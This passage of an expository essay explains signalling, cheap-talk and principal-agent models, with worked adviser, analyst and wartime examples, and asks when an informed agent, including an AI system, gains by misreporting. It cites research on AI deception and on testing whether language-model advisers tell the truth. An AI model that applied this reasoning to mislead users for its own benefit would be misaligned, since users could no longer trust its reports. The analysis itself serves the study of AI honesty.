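# When misreporting is the best policy: signalling games, principal-agent models and deception by AI

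## What do these models contain, and what counts as misreporting?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. One branch deals with communication between parties who have different information and different goals, such as a seller and a buyer, or a job applicant and an employer. According to Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007), the earliest work concerned education as a signal to employers and signalling among animals, and economists developed the general model in the 1980s. Some of these models show the conditions under which a party with private information does best by reporting it falsely.

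Researchers have begun to apply the same tools to AI systems. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) is a recent example, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a signalling game in which the sender acts again after the receiver has acted. The tools are attractive because an AI system may have goals or abilities that its developers cannot observe, and the developers must act on what the system outputs. It therefore matters when misreporting is the best policy for an informed agent, and whether the answer applies generally to agents that reason from goals to means or only to the particular games that economists chose to study.

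### An adviser and a client

Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Financial Advice*, model a common situation in which a client consults an adviser before choosing between two options, such as an investment fund and a savings account. (They cite a survey in which 73 per cent of US retail investors consulted an adviser before buying shares.) The fund is better for some clients and the account for others, but the client cannot tell which type he is. The adviser looks at his circumstances and estimates the probability, q, that the fund suits him better. She then recommends one option, and he chooses.

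This example has all the parts of the standard model. The adviser is the sender and the client is the receiver. Her private fact, q, is her type. Her recommendation is the message and his purchase is the action. Both have payoffs. The adviser collects a commission f if the client buys the fund and nothing if he opens the account. She also bears a loss L whenever he ends up with the wrong option, because he may complain or sue, or because she has a conscience.

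Suppose the client will do as she suggests. If she recommends the fund she expects f − (1 − q)L, and if she recommends the account she expects −qL. The two are equal at

q* = 1/2 − f/(2L)

and above that cutoff she recommends the fund. With no commission the cutoff is 1/2, which is also where the client would want it. Now let the commission be 200 and the loss 500 (the figures are only for illustration). The cutoff drops to 0.3. For any q between 0.3 and 0.5 the adviser recommends the fund while believing that the account would probably serve the client better. Malice plays no part in this. She dislikes unsuitable sales, and she also likes the fee.

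A policy specifies what a player does for each thing it may observe. The adviser's policy is to recommend the fund whenever q is at least 0.3, and the client's is to do what the adviser recommends. A policy is a best response if no other policy would do better against the other player's policy. By the arithmetic above, the adviser's cutoff is a best response to an obedient client. Whether obedience is a best response to the cutoff depends on what the client should believe when he hears the advice. Let q be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A client who knows about the cutoff and hears "buy the fund" can infer that q is between 0.3 and 1, which averages 0.65, so the fund is the better bet. If he hears "open the account", q averages 0.15, so the account is the better bet. Obedience is therefore a best response to the cutoff.

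The two policies therefore form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its own policy and the client's beliefs fit the policy the adviser actually follows. The name comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The client has good reason to keep listening to an adviser he knows is biased, because following her gets him the suitable option 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without advice. With an adviser who earned no commission, the figure would be 75 per cent.

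Equilibria differ in how much the receiver learns. In a pooling equilibrium, all types behave alike. If the adviser's loss from a bad sale were 150 instead of 500, the fee of 200 would outweigh it even when she was certain the fund was wrong for the client, so she would recommend the fund to everybody. In a separating equilibrium, different types behave differently, and the receiver learns the private fact exactly. An adviser without a commission wants what her client wants, so she could tell him the value of q and he could believe her. The equilibrium with the cutoff at 0.3 falls between these, since the client learns only whether q is above or below the cutoff.

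There is also a babbling equilibrium, in which the adviser's words bear no relation to q and the client ignores them. She has no reason to choose her words with care if he ignores them, and he is right to ignore words chosen without care. Such an equilibrium exists whenever messages have no direct effect on either player's payoff, and Sobel points out that this is true even when the two players have identical interests. The theory therefore rarely gives one prediction for a game. It usually gives several possible equilibria, often including one in which no information is communicated.

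### What the receiver can do

The models fall into three families according to what the receiver can do. In the first, called cheap talk, the receiver can only interpret the sender's messages. These messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be checked. The adviser's game is a cheap-talk model because her fee and her loss depend on what the client buys, not on what she tells him.

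In the second family, the receiver can observe behaviour that costs the sender something, and costs some types more than others. In Michael Spence's classic example, a worker cannot prove ability to an employer but can acquire education. If able workers find education easier, an employer who sees a degree can reasonably infer ability, even if the worker learned nothing useful. The adviser might similarly promise to pay the client 1,000 if the fund turns out to be wrong for him. The promise costs her 100 on average at q = 0.9 and 600 at q = 0.4, so the client learns more from it than from any amount of enthusiasm. Inderst and Ottaviani leave such warranties out of their model because nobody may be able to verify the outcome well enough to uphold a claim. Economists often treat cheap talk as the special case of a signalling game where the signal is free, but "signalling" without qualification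 usually means the costly kind.

In the third family, known as mechanism design, the receiver moves first and commits to rules. Leonid Hurwicz gave the field its basic definition in 1960. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007) on that year's economics award describes a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every set of messages. Its examples of misreporting include sellers who overstate their costs to raise the price, beneficiaries of a joint project who understate its value to them, and well-insured workers who falsely claim to be sick. When one party sets the terms and another carries out the task, economists call them the principal and the agent. They also distinguish signalling, in which the informed party moves first, from screening, in which the uninformed party does (*Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling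 and Screening Models*).

Commitment can remove the adviser's incentive to misreport. Suppose a regulator requires the same fee whichever option the client picks. The difference in commissions is then zero, the cutoff returns to 1/2, and an honest recommendation is the adviser's best policy at every value of q. A mechanism with this property is called incentive compatible. The regulator doesn't need to see q or catch anyone lying, but it must be able to fix the fees in advance and keep to them, which the client can't do.

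The sender can also be the party that commits. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, classifies models of communication largely by which party can commit. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits in advance to a rule for what she will disclose. She can bring about more outcomes than under cheap talk because she no longer has to want to follow her rule once she has seen the facts. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (2026) contrasts this arrangement, where the receiver responds to a strategy he already knows, with the one that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced in 1982, where neither side can commit. This assumption is easy to overlook when applying results from economics to AI, but a theorem about a sender who has committed to a disclosure rule may not hold for one who is free to say anything.

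### Lying, deception and damage

So far "misreport" has had only an intuitive meaning. When the adviser recommends the fund at q = 0.4, one could say that she has lied to the client, misled him or harmed him. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) defines each of these separately, and a recommendation can meet one definition without meeting another.

Lying requires only that messages have accepted meanings. Suppose everyone understands a message to mean "the true state belongs to this set". The message is a lie if the sender believes the true state is outside the set. If the state is inside the set, the message is true, but it is the whole truth only when it names the state exactly. Whether a message is a lie doesn't depend on the listener or on the speaker's intention. Sobel departs here from a tradition going back to Augustine, in which a liar must mean to deceive. He finds some support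 in an experiment by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who gave people eight stories that varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three features affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most. A misreport is a lie in Sobel's sense. If "buy the fund" has the accepted meaning "the fund is more likely than not to suit you", the adviser misreports by saying it at q = 0.4.

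Deception concerns what the receiver comes to believe, or more exactly what the sender expects him to believe. Write μ(θ | m) for the probability that he gives to state θ after hearing message m. When θ is the true state, m is deceptive if the sender could have sent some other message n such that

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) r

where n leaves the true state with some probability, p is at least 0 and less than 1, and r is a belief that gives the true state no chance at all. In words, the beliefs that m produces are the beliefs that n would have produced, diluted with something false. If there are only two possible states, this just means that another available message would have given the truth a higher probability. With more states the condition is stricter, because the true state must shrink by at least as large a factor as any of its rivals.

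A lie does not always deceive. Suppose advisers describe every fund one grade too high, calling a poor one "fair", a fair one "good" and a good one "excellent", and every client knows this. Each description is false by its accepted meaning, but clients still work out the true grade with certainty, so no other message could have made their beliefs more accurate. Sobel gives inflated sales claims and letters of recommendation as real examples, provided the audience fully discounts them.

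Deception does not require a lie. Suppose a fund is either sound or poor, and the client initially thinks the two are equally likely. The adviser knows it is poor. She truthfully tells him that its charges are rather high, which raises his probability that it is poor from 50 to 60 per cent. She does not show him the auditor's report, which would have raised it to 100. By the definition, she has deceived him, because she could have sent a message that left him nearer the truth.

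Some readers will object that the client knows more than he did before the adviser spoke. Compared with the beliefs he started from, she has informed him, if grudgingly. Sobel considers this baseline and rejects it, partly because it can leave a sender with no way to avoid deceiving, whereas his own definition always leaves her one. His definition also implies that an adviser cannot deceive a client who ignores her altogether, however many false things she says, because no message of hers would have changed his mind. Both consequences seem right, but the definition is broad and counts a good deal of ordinary reticence as deception.

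A message is damaging if a different message would have led the receiver to take an action that left him better off in the true state. Suppose the suitable option is worth 1,000 to the client and the unsuitable one is worth nothing. At q = 0.4, he hears "buy the fund", buys it, and can expect 400. If the adviser had said "open the account", he could have expected 600, so her message damaged him by 200.

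Whether it also deceived him depends on what kind of client he is. Inderst and Ottaviani distinguish wary clients, who allow for the commission, from credulous ones, who take a recommendation at face value. The credulous client hears "buy the fund" and concludes that q is at least 0.5. This rules out the true value, which "open the account" would not have done, so she has deceived him. The wary client concludes only that q is at least 0.3, which is true. He would have taken "open the account" to mean that q was below 0.3, so she had no better message available. Her recommendation is a lie to both clients and harms them equally, but it deceives only the credulous one. Wariness does not always protect a listener, and economists disagree about whether a listener who expects exaggeration can be deceived at all.

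Other definitions of deception add conditions. The US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines count a practice as deceptive only if it has a material effect on a consumer who is acting reasonably, which is closer to what Sobel calls damage. Philosophers mostly require that the speaker cause a false belief intentionally, as do causal definitions made for AI agents. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, drops intention and says instead that an AI system deceives when its signals lead the receiver to form incorrect beliefs and to act in ways that ultimately benefit the system. A doctor who hides the details of a terminal diagnosis purely to spare the patient would deceive by Sobel's definition but not by this one. The same is true of an AI system that tells a user a comforting falsehood and gains nothing from it, so a count of deceptive outputs depends on the definition as well as on the system.

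## How much truth survives when talk is free and interests differ?

The adviser could misreport in only one direction and by only one amount, because her client had only two options. Much advice concerns a quantity, such as how much to invest or how long to wait before an operation. The speaker can then exaggerate, and the listener can discount what he hears, by a little or a lot. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information gets through in such cases. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare introduces their model with two easy cases. An employer who asks applicants how good they are learns nothing, because they will all say they are good, whereas people whose interests coincide can inform each other just by talking. The model covers the cases in between, where interests coincide only partly.

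Suppose the adviser knows θ, the share of his savings that her client should put into a fund. The client knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After she speaks, he invests a share a. His loss is (a − θ)², so he wants to invest exactly θ. Her loss is (a − θ − b)², so she wants him to invest θ + b. This b is her bias, and her words are cheap talk. Economists call this version the uniform-quadratic case, after the even spread of θ and the squared losses, and many applications rely on it.

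### Why full honesty fails

Suppose that b is 0.05, that she always states the true share, and that he always believes her. When θ is 0.40, she would like him to invest 0.45, and she can get him to do so by saying "0.45", which cuts her loss from 0.0025 to zero. She gains by overstating the share at every θ below 1, so honesty is not a best response to a client who believes her.

He might learn to subtract 0.05 from whatever she says, but she would then add 0.10, and he would have to subtract 0.10. No discount can reliably give him the exact value of θ, because she could use any method that did to make him act as if the state were θ + b. Inventing a new language fails for the same reason.

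This argument works only if the sender can exaggerate slightly. Wolitzky gives an example in which θ can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, a trusted sender who sees 0 will claim 1/4, because the receiver's action is then 1/16 from her ideal instead of 3/16. If the bias is only 1/16, she tells the truth, because claiming 1/4, the smallest exaggeration available, would move the action 3/16 past her ideal, while the truth leaves it only 1/16 short.

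When θ can take any value there are no such gaps. The players can create them, however, by speaking vaguely.

### How vagueness makes talk credible

We divide the scale from 0 to 1 into N intervals and let the adviser say only which one contains θ. The client invests the midpoint of that interval, since θ is equally likely to be anywhere inside it. We still need to find intervals that the adviser will report correctly.

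Take an interval from x to y and the next one from y to z. When θ is exactly y, she must be indifferent between the two messages. If she preferred the higher one there, she would also prefer it when θ was slightly below y, and she would then report the wrong interval. With squared losses she is indifferent when her ideal investment, y + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

y + b = ½ [(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2]

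which rearranges to

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. The adviser's high messages are less precise than her low ones because she would like the client to invest more than he should.

Suppose the lowest interval has length ℓ. The N lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), and they must also add up to 1, so

ℓ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N

Every interval must have positive length, so N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. This limits how finely the adviser can communicate. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) uses the same recursion in a model where the bias is proportional to an estimate of a second quantity, so changing the estimate changes how finely the sender can communicate.

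No code can do better here than vague intervals. Wolitzky's lecture includes a short proof, which is simpler still with squared losses. Suppose that in some equilibrium the client sometimes invests a and sometimes a larger share a′. At some state the adviser is indifferent between the two. Below that state she prefers a, and above it she prefers a′, so a client who invests a knows that θ is no higher than the indifference point and invests no more than that. The adviser's ideal investment at that point is higher by b and, with squared losses, lies halfway between a and a′, so a′ exceeds a by at least 2b. Full honesty would require investments arbitrarily close together, so no code can achieve it, and every equilibrium amounts to a finite set of intervals. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original 1982 proof that these equilibria exist, but the theorem is correct,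 and they supplied a valid proof.

### A bias of one twentieth

With b = 1/20, three intervals satisfy the condition, since 2 × (1/20) × 3 × 2 = 0.6, but four do not, since 2 × (1/20) × 4 × 3 = 1.2. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 2/15, and each of the others is 1/5 longer than the one before.

| Where θ lies | Length of interval | What the client invests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2/15 | 2/15 | 1/15 (about 7%) |
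| 2/15 to 7/15 | 5/15 | 3/10 (30%) |
| 7/15 to 1 | 8/15 | 11/15 (about 73%) |

For example, suppose θ is 0.40 and the adviser would like the client to invest 0.45. If she sends the correct message, the client invests 0.30, which is 0.15 too low for her. If she sends the highest message, the client invests 0.73, which is 0.28 too high. She therefore sends the correct message, although she would have said "0.45" to a client who took numbers at face value.

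The client's expected loss is his average squared error after he hears the message. An interval of length ℓ contributes ℓ³/12 to this loss, and the three contributions add up to about 0.016. With full honesty he would lose nothing, and without advice he would invest one half and lose 1/12, or about 0.083, on average. The vague messages therefore remove about 81 per cent of his uncertainty, measured by the variance of θ.

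With N intervals, his loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. The table gives this loss for several biases, using the largest N each allows. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) use four of these biases (0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12) as benchmarks for testing language models.

| Bias b | Largest number of intervals | Client's expected loss | Uncertainty removed |
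|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 | 84% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 | 68% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 | 58% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | 0% |

When the conflict of interest is small, the adviser can still convey most of the truth, but communication stops altogether once the bias reaches a quarter of the scale. Even then, the adviser has no credible way to tell the client whether θ is high or low, although both want the client to invest more when it is high.

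The loss is still large compared with the disagreement that causes it. For small biases the client loses roughly b/3, but he would lose only b² if the adviser got exactly what she wanted. At b = 0.01, the actual loss is about 33 times larger. His typical error is then nearly 0.06, although she wanted to shift his investment by only 0.01. Whether the model is reassuring about slightly biased advisers depends on which comparison one cares about.

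Communication also depends on more than the size of the bias. Suppose the adviser wants the client to invest as much as possible whatever θ is. She would always send whichever message led to the largest investment, so he could learn nothing from it. Wolitzky describes an example by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a seller is just as single-minded but can still communicate. She has two goods and wants the buyer to buy either one. The value to him of each good, and of buying nothing, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only she knows the values of the goods. If she says nothing, he expects either good to be worth 1/2 and buys half the time. If she truthfully says which good is better, he expects it to be worth 2/3 and buys two thirds of the time. He believes her because she doesn't care which good he buys.

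The example fails if she earns slightly more on one of the goods, because she would then recommend that one every time. Wolitzky raises this as a general doubt about equilibria in which the sender is indifferent between all her messages.

### Why the adviser would like to be bound to honesty

In this model, the adviser loses as well as the client. Her expected loss in any equilibrium equals his plus b². With b = 1/20, her expected loss is about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if she were fully honest and the client believed her.

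This is because she cannot fool him on average. When his beliefs fit her policy, he invests the average value of θ given what he has heard, so his errors cancel out over all the states. His average investment is 1/2 whether she is honest, vague or silent. She therefore cannot raise his average investment, and her bias lowers her expected payoff by b² whatever her policy. Her policy can change only how closely his investment follows θ, and she cares about this as much as he does.

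So before she learns θ, she would welcome a device that forced her to report it. If she could commit to any disclosure rule she liked, she would choose full disclosure. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a receiver who changes his beliefs less than the evidence warrants, provided the sender can inform him only once. If she can inform him again after disclosing the highest possible state, she gains by repeating the disclosure, because it raises his belief further.

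Once she knows θ, she may no longer want to be held to honesty. If θ is 0.25, for example, the middle message leads the client to invest 0.30, which is exactly what she wants, so she prefers the vague equilibrium to forced honesty. She has this preference in about 27 per cent of states. Even in the others, she would rather exaggerate to a client who believed her than tell him the truth. A promise of honesty made beforehand is therefore worthless unless something enforces it.

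The client has a similar difficulty. If he could commit to following her advice exactly, she would recommend θ + b and he would lose at most 0.0025, instead of 0.016. But after hearing the recommendation he would know θ and want to subtract b, and she would foresee this. Both would gain if either could commit, which is one reason the result is less bleak for institutions than for strangers.

Repeated dealings offer a partial substitute. If the truth comes out after each round, the client can threaten to ignore the adviser forever once he catches her exaggerating. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, point out that carrying out the threat would hurt both client and adviser, so they would be tempted to forget the offence and start again. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that when players can renegotiate, the client cannot get close to his favourite outcome, in which she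 tells the truth and he uses it entirely for his own benefit. He has to share the benefit with her. She might report θ truthfully while he invests a little more than θ, or she might inflate her report while he pretends to believe it. With b = 0.05, investing θ + 0.02 would give him a loss of 0.0004 and her a loss of 0.0009, so even with this concession he does far better than in a single encounter.

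Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that the version without commitment is the right one for language models that give advice, because a model produces its answer after seeing the relevant input and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. The second reason seems weaker, since a developer fixes much of a model's policy in training, before any particular question arises, although users usually have no way to confirm what that policy is.

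### Which equilibrium should one expect?

When b = 1/20, there are two other equilibria besides the three-interval one. In the first, the adviser reveals only whether θ is below or above 0.4, and the client invests 0.2 or 0.7 accordingly, with an expected loss of about 0.023. In the second, she babbles and he invests one half. The ceiling on N limits how much the adviser can reveal in equilibrium, but the players might play an equilibrium in which she reveals less.

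Crawford and Sobel prove, under conditions that this case meets, that before the adviser learns θ, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find this a compelling reason to expect that equilibrium, since the adviser speaks after she has learned θ and may then prefer another. At θ = 0.45, for instance, babbling gives her exactly the investment she wants. The usual methods for eliminating implausible equilibria do not help. They restrict what the receiver may infer from an unexpected message, but when talk is free, one can always construct the equilibrium so that the sender uses every message and none is unexpected.

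Chen and colleagues propose a different test, "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium passes if the adviser with the lowest possible θ does at least as well in it as she would if she could prove that θ was 0. In the example, if she proved this, the client would invest nothing. She wants him to invest 0.05, so she would lose 0.0025.

| Equilibrium | What the client invests when θ = 0 | Adviser's loss | Passes the test? |
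|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.50 | 0.2025 | No |
| Two intervals | 0.20 | 0.0225 | No |
| Three intervals | 0.067 | 0.0003 | Yes |

Only the most informative equilibrium passes the test, and Chen and colleagues show that this holds generally under a regularity condition that the uniform-quadratic case satisfies. In that case, the result follows because an equilibrium fails when its lowest interval is longer than 4b, which is exactly when there is room for one more interval.

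The test imagines an adviser who wants to prove that θ is low even though her bias is upward. This happens in the babbling equilibrium, where the client invests half his savings. That is far more than even she thinks right at θ = 0, so in that case she wants him to know the truth. Chen and colleagues add that an adviser with any higher θ would rather have the client know it than have him take it for 0, so it is only a modest assumption for him to treat a surprising message as coming from the lowest type. They also derive the test from games in which a few players are naively honest or credulous, or in which lying slightly lowers the adviser's payoff, by letting these departures shrink to zero.

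These derivations assume that the adviser makes weakly higher claims at higher values of θ, and the one based on lying costs also requires the client's response to rise with the claim. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) build such an assumption into the game in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*. Under the usual regularity condition, repeatedly discarding inferior strategies leaves a single equilibrium, and players who keep adjusting to each other's latest behaviour also reach it. There is therefore a fairly good case for expecting an informative equilibrium where people share a language in which higher claims go with higher values. Without a convention of this kind, the payoffs don't rule out babbling.

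### Vague messages need not be false

The adviser who sees θ = 0.40 can say "somewhere between 13 and 47 per cent". This withholds the exact figure from the client, but it is true, so it is not a lie in Sobel's sense. It is also not deceptive in his sense, because either of her other two messages would have led the client to rule out the true value.

She could also convey the same information with false statements, like the advisers who describe every fund one grade too high. If she says "20 per cent" for the lowest interval, "60 per cent" for the middle one and "100 per cent" for the highest, a client who knows her habit invests the same share and suffers the same loss as before. Because words are free in the model, she has no reason to prefer the accurate phrases to the inflated ones. The theorem limits how much the client can learn, but not how often the adviser says something untrue.

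Crawford makes a similar point about his own model in *Deceived while Rational?* (2019). He notes that the model's informative equilibria all involve "intentional vagueness" and that equilibrium explains neither systematic deception nor why liars tend to lie in the direction that would benefit them if the listener believed them. The adviser's best policy in her game is to exaggerate if the client believes every number, but she can do no better than name the right interval if the client's beliefs fit her policy.

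## If everyone expects exaggeration, is anyone deceived?

An adviser can misreport all the time without fooling a client who knows her policy. But if her choice of words doesn't directly affect her payoff, she has no reason to prefer inflated words to accurate ones. Economists have found reasons for her to exaggerate by changing the model. If lying itself lowers her payoff, she exaggerates and the client corrects for it. She also exaggerates when some clients believe whatever they hear, and those clients end up with false beliefs.

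### When lying has a price

In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) let the sender's payoff depend directly on how far her message is from the truth. Misreporting may lower her payoff because she faces fines, has to forge evidence, or dislikes lying.

Suppose an analyst knows θ, the change in a company's profits next year in billions, which can be any number, positive or negative. An investor hears her forecast m and acts on an estimate a. His loss is (a − θ)², as before. The analyst would like him to act on θ + b, and a false forecast costs her k(m − θ)², so her total loss is

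(a − θ − b)² + k(m − θ)²

If she inflates her forecast by e and he subtracts d from whatever she says, he acts on θ + e − d. Her loss is then (e − d − b)² + ke², which is smallest when

e = (b + d)/(1 + k)

In equilibrium he subtracts exactly what she adds. Setting e equal to d gives an inflation of b/k.

With b = 0.05 and k = 0.5, she inflates every forecast by 0.1. When θ is 0.4, she forecasts 0.5, and he subtracts 0.1 and acts on 0.4. Her forecasts are always false, but they never give him a false belief about θ because he corrects for the inflation.

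Now suppose he takes her forecasts at face value, and she knows it. Then d is zero and she inflates by b/(1 + k), or about 0.033. She exaggerates a third as much as before, but he believes her, so his estimate is 0.033 too high. The size of a misreport is therefore a poor guide to how far it misleads.

If this investor caught on and began to subtract 0.033, she would raise her inflation to 0.056. If he then subtracted 0.056, she would raise it to 0.070, and further rounds would take it to 0.080 and on towards 0.1. When talk was free, every discount led to a larger exaggeration, without end. Here the increases shrink and the exaggeration settles, because each further step away from the truth costs her more than the last.

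She would do worse by telling the truth. He expects inflation, so he would read an honest forecast of 0.4 as 0.3, leaving her with a loss of 0.0225, compared with 0.0075 if she inflates as expected. If she could prove in advance that she would be honest, her loss would be only 0.0025. Her lies therefore add 0.005 to her loss and gain her nothing. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, likens this waste to that of Spence's workers, who pay for education that teaches them nothing useful.

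Lowering k makes any given lie less costly but increases the total waste. Her lying costs come to b²/k, so if k fell from 0.5 to 0.05, she would inflate by 1 instead of 0.1 and her lying costs would be ten times as high. The investor would still learn θ exactly.

### Why reports bunch at the top

These results change somewhat when θ has a floor or a ceiling. Kartik and colleagues work out a case where θ cannot be below zero. In the least wasteful equilibrium, an analyst who sees θ = 0 reports it honestly, because nobody could infer a lower value. With the same b and k, inflation rises quickly with θ, reaching 0.05 at θ ≈ 0.02 and 0.09 at θ ≈ 0.14, and approaches 0.1 as θ grows further.

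Exaggeration hides more when claims have an upper limit. Suppose the earlier adviser, whose client must invest a share of his savings between 0 and 1, cannot claim more than 1. She has to exaggerate to set herself apart from advisers with lower values of θ, but when θ is near 1 she has no room to do so. With b = 0.05 and k = 0.5, her claim would already reach 1 when θ was 0.9. Kartik proves that no equilibrium in which advisers with higher θ make higher claims can reveal every θ, as long as the adviser with the highest θ would prefer to tell the truth if her claim did not affect the client's decision. In the equilibria he studies, advisers with low θ make inflated claims that still reveal θ, while those with high θ all make the highest claim, so the client cannot tell them apart.

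His formulas put the dividing line in this example at about 0.88. When θ is above the line, the adviser always says "1" and the client invests 0.94. The client correctly believes that θ lies between 0.88 and 1, not that it is 1. His expected loss is about 0.00015, roughly a hundredth of what it was under cheap talk. A moderate cost of lying restores nearly all the information that cheap talk destroyed, even though almost every statement is now literally false.

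The cost of lying also affects whether the client should listen to the adviser or let her decide. If he lets her decide, he loses b², or 0.0025. This is less than he loses under cheap talk, and Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that the same holds in the uniform-quadratic case for every bias at which cheap talk conveys anything. But it is much more than he loses by listening to an adviser who finds lying costly. Kartik proves that listening is better whenever k is at least 1/4 and b is below 3/16, and his numerical results extend this to every positive b. As k shrinks towards zero, however, the pooling spreads down the scale until hardly any adviser reveals θ exactly.

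The model assumes that the cost of misreporting depends on what the words literally mean, not on how the listener interprets them. This fits fines and forged accounts better than it fits conscience. An analyst who dislikes misleading people may feel little guilt about an exaggerated figure if everyone corrects for it. If that guilt were her only cost, it would disappear in the equilibrium it was supposed to support. Kartik raises the possibility that such costs depend on the listener's interpretation, but leaves it for later research.

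### When some listeners take claims at face value

Suppose again that there is no penalty for lying, but the analyst is now addressing a whole market. A share α of investors believe her forecast, and the rest know her policy. She cares only about their average response. If she inflates by e, the credulous investors act on θ + e and the others on θ, so the average is θ + αe. She wants it to be θ + b, which she can achieve exactly by inflating by b/α.

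With b = 0.05 and a quarter of investors credulous, she overstates θ by 0.2. The sophisticated investors subtract 0.2 and lose nothing, while the credulous ones are wrong by 0.2. In the model, this problem gets worse as credulous investors become rarer. If only 5 per cent of investors were credulous, she would have to overstate θ by 1 to move the average as far as she wanted. Each credulous investor's squared error would rise from 0.04 to 1, and the total across the market would rise fivefold, even though fewer investors were deceived.

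This result holds only if no claim is too extreme for a credulous investor to believe. Kartik and colleagues let such investors discount forecasts somewhat, but the analyst must still be able to move their beliefs as far as she likes by making a large enough claim. Real investors would presumably stop believing her at some point. The more robust lesson is that sceptics do not protect the credulous people around them, because the analyst has no reason to tone down her forecasts for sceptics, who correct for the exaggeration anyway.

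The inflation is also b/q when there is a single investor who is credulous with probability q, but in this case the analyst doesn't get her way. With q at a quarter she again overstates by 0.2, which would lead a credulous investor to act on θ + 0.2, well above the θ + 0.05 she wants. The risk of overshooting takes the place of a lying cost and stops her from exaggerating further. As Kartik and colleagues point out, the investor doesn't actually have to be credulous, as long as the analyst thinks he might be. Exaggeration could therefore persist in a market where nobody believed it.

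Crawford describes a case based on a US Securities and Exchange Commission complaint. Merrill Lynch analysts rated shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), but during the technology boom of 1999 to 2001 one of them, Henry Blodget, gave no internet company a 4 or a 5. He rated one company, LifeMinders, 2 for the short run and 1 for the long run while Merrill Lynch sought its banking business. He kept those ratings as the share price fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, and privately told colleagues that the company was terrible. An investor who knew that Blodget never used the bottom of the scale could allow for it, but one who read the scale literally could not. Regulators later banned Blodget from the industry for life.

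The case for regulation depends on whether such literal readers exist. In the pure cheap-talk model, bias hurts the sender too, so the firm would choose to separate its analysts from its bankers. If some investors are credulous, Kartik and colleagues argue, the firm can gain from misleading them and may not separate the two groups unless the law requires it. Compulsory separation would then protect the credulous investors without harming the others.

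### Lying to an enemy about one's plans

People can be deceived even by an enemy, whose word they have reason to doubt. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais, and the Germans put too much of their defence there. Crawford used a simplified version of this episode in a 2003 paper on messages about the sender's intentions.

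Suppose, for illustration, that an undefended Calais is worth 2 to the Allies, an undefended Normandy 1, and a defended beach nothing, and that the Germans lose whatever the Allies gain. Without messages, the Germans defend Calais with probability 2/3, the Allies attack it with probability 1/3, and the Allies' expected gain is 2/3. Adding a message, such as a fake army, doesn't change this if both sides are fully rational, because rational enemies ignore each other's messages. If the Germans could infer anything useful about the real plan from the fake army, they would gain by acting on it and the Allies would lose the same amount, so the Allies would do better to make the message uninformative.

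Crawford's model includes players who start from the literal meaning of a message and think only a few steps ahead. The most naive sender tells the truth, and the most naive receiver believes the message. A slightly more cunning sender expects to be believed, so she lies. A warier receiver expects a lie and does the opposite of what the message suggests, and a sender who expects this reversal tells the truth. Economists call this level-k thinking, where k is the number of steps (and is unrelated to the cost of lying). Crawford also includes sophisticated players, who know how common each kind of player is and choose the best response.

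If sophisticated players are common, the outcome is the same as it would be without messages. If they are rare, sophisticated Allies send whatever message fools the most common kind of German. That message can also mislead a sophisticated German, who treats it as a clue to how the sender thinks. Because most senders follow simple rules, he sensibly acts as though this one does too, which is a mistake when the sender is sophisticated.

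The model also suggests why the Allies didn't feint at Normandy on D-Day and take Calais, the better prize, if they expected the trick to work. Crawford finds no sensible equilibrium in which sophisticated Allies do this. If a sophisticated German expected them to, any other message would convince him that he was facing a rule-follower, and his response to it would tempt sophisticated Allies to attack Normandy after all.

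The truth can mislead just as well as a lie in such games. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the defeated general Cao Cao must escape by either an easy road or a terrible one. His pursuer Kongming waits on the terrible road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao decides that the fires must be a trick to keep him away, takes that road and walks into the ambush. Crawford puts Cao Cao's thinking at level 2 and Kongming's at level 3. Kongming's true message gave Cao Cao a false belief, even though Cao Cao was trying hard not to be gullible.

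### Knowing how often, but not when

The simple players in Crawford's model have mistaken ideas about how other people choose. In Ettinger and Jehiel's *A Theory of Deception* (2010), players have correct but coarse information about each other's policies, and they adopt the simplest theory that fits it.

Sobel sets out one of their examples. Row and Column play the game below twice. The table shows what Row gains and Column loses.

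| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 5 | 3 |
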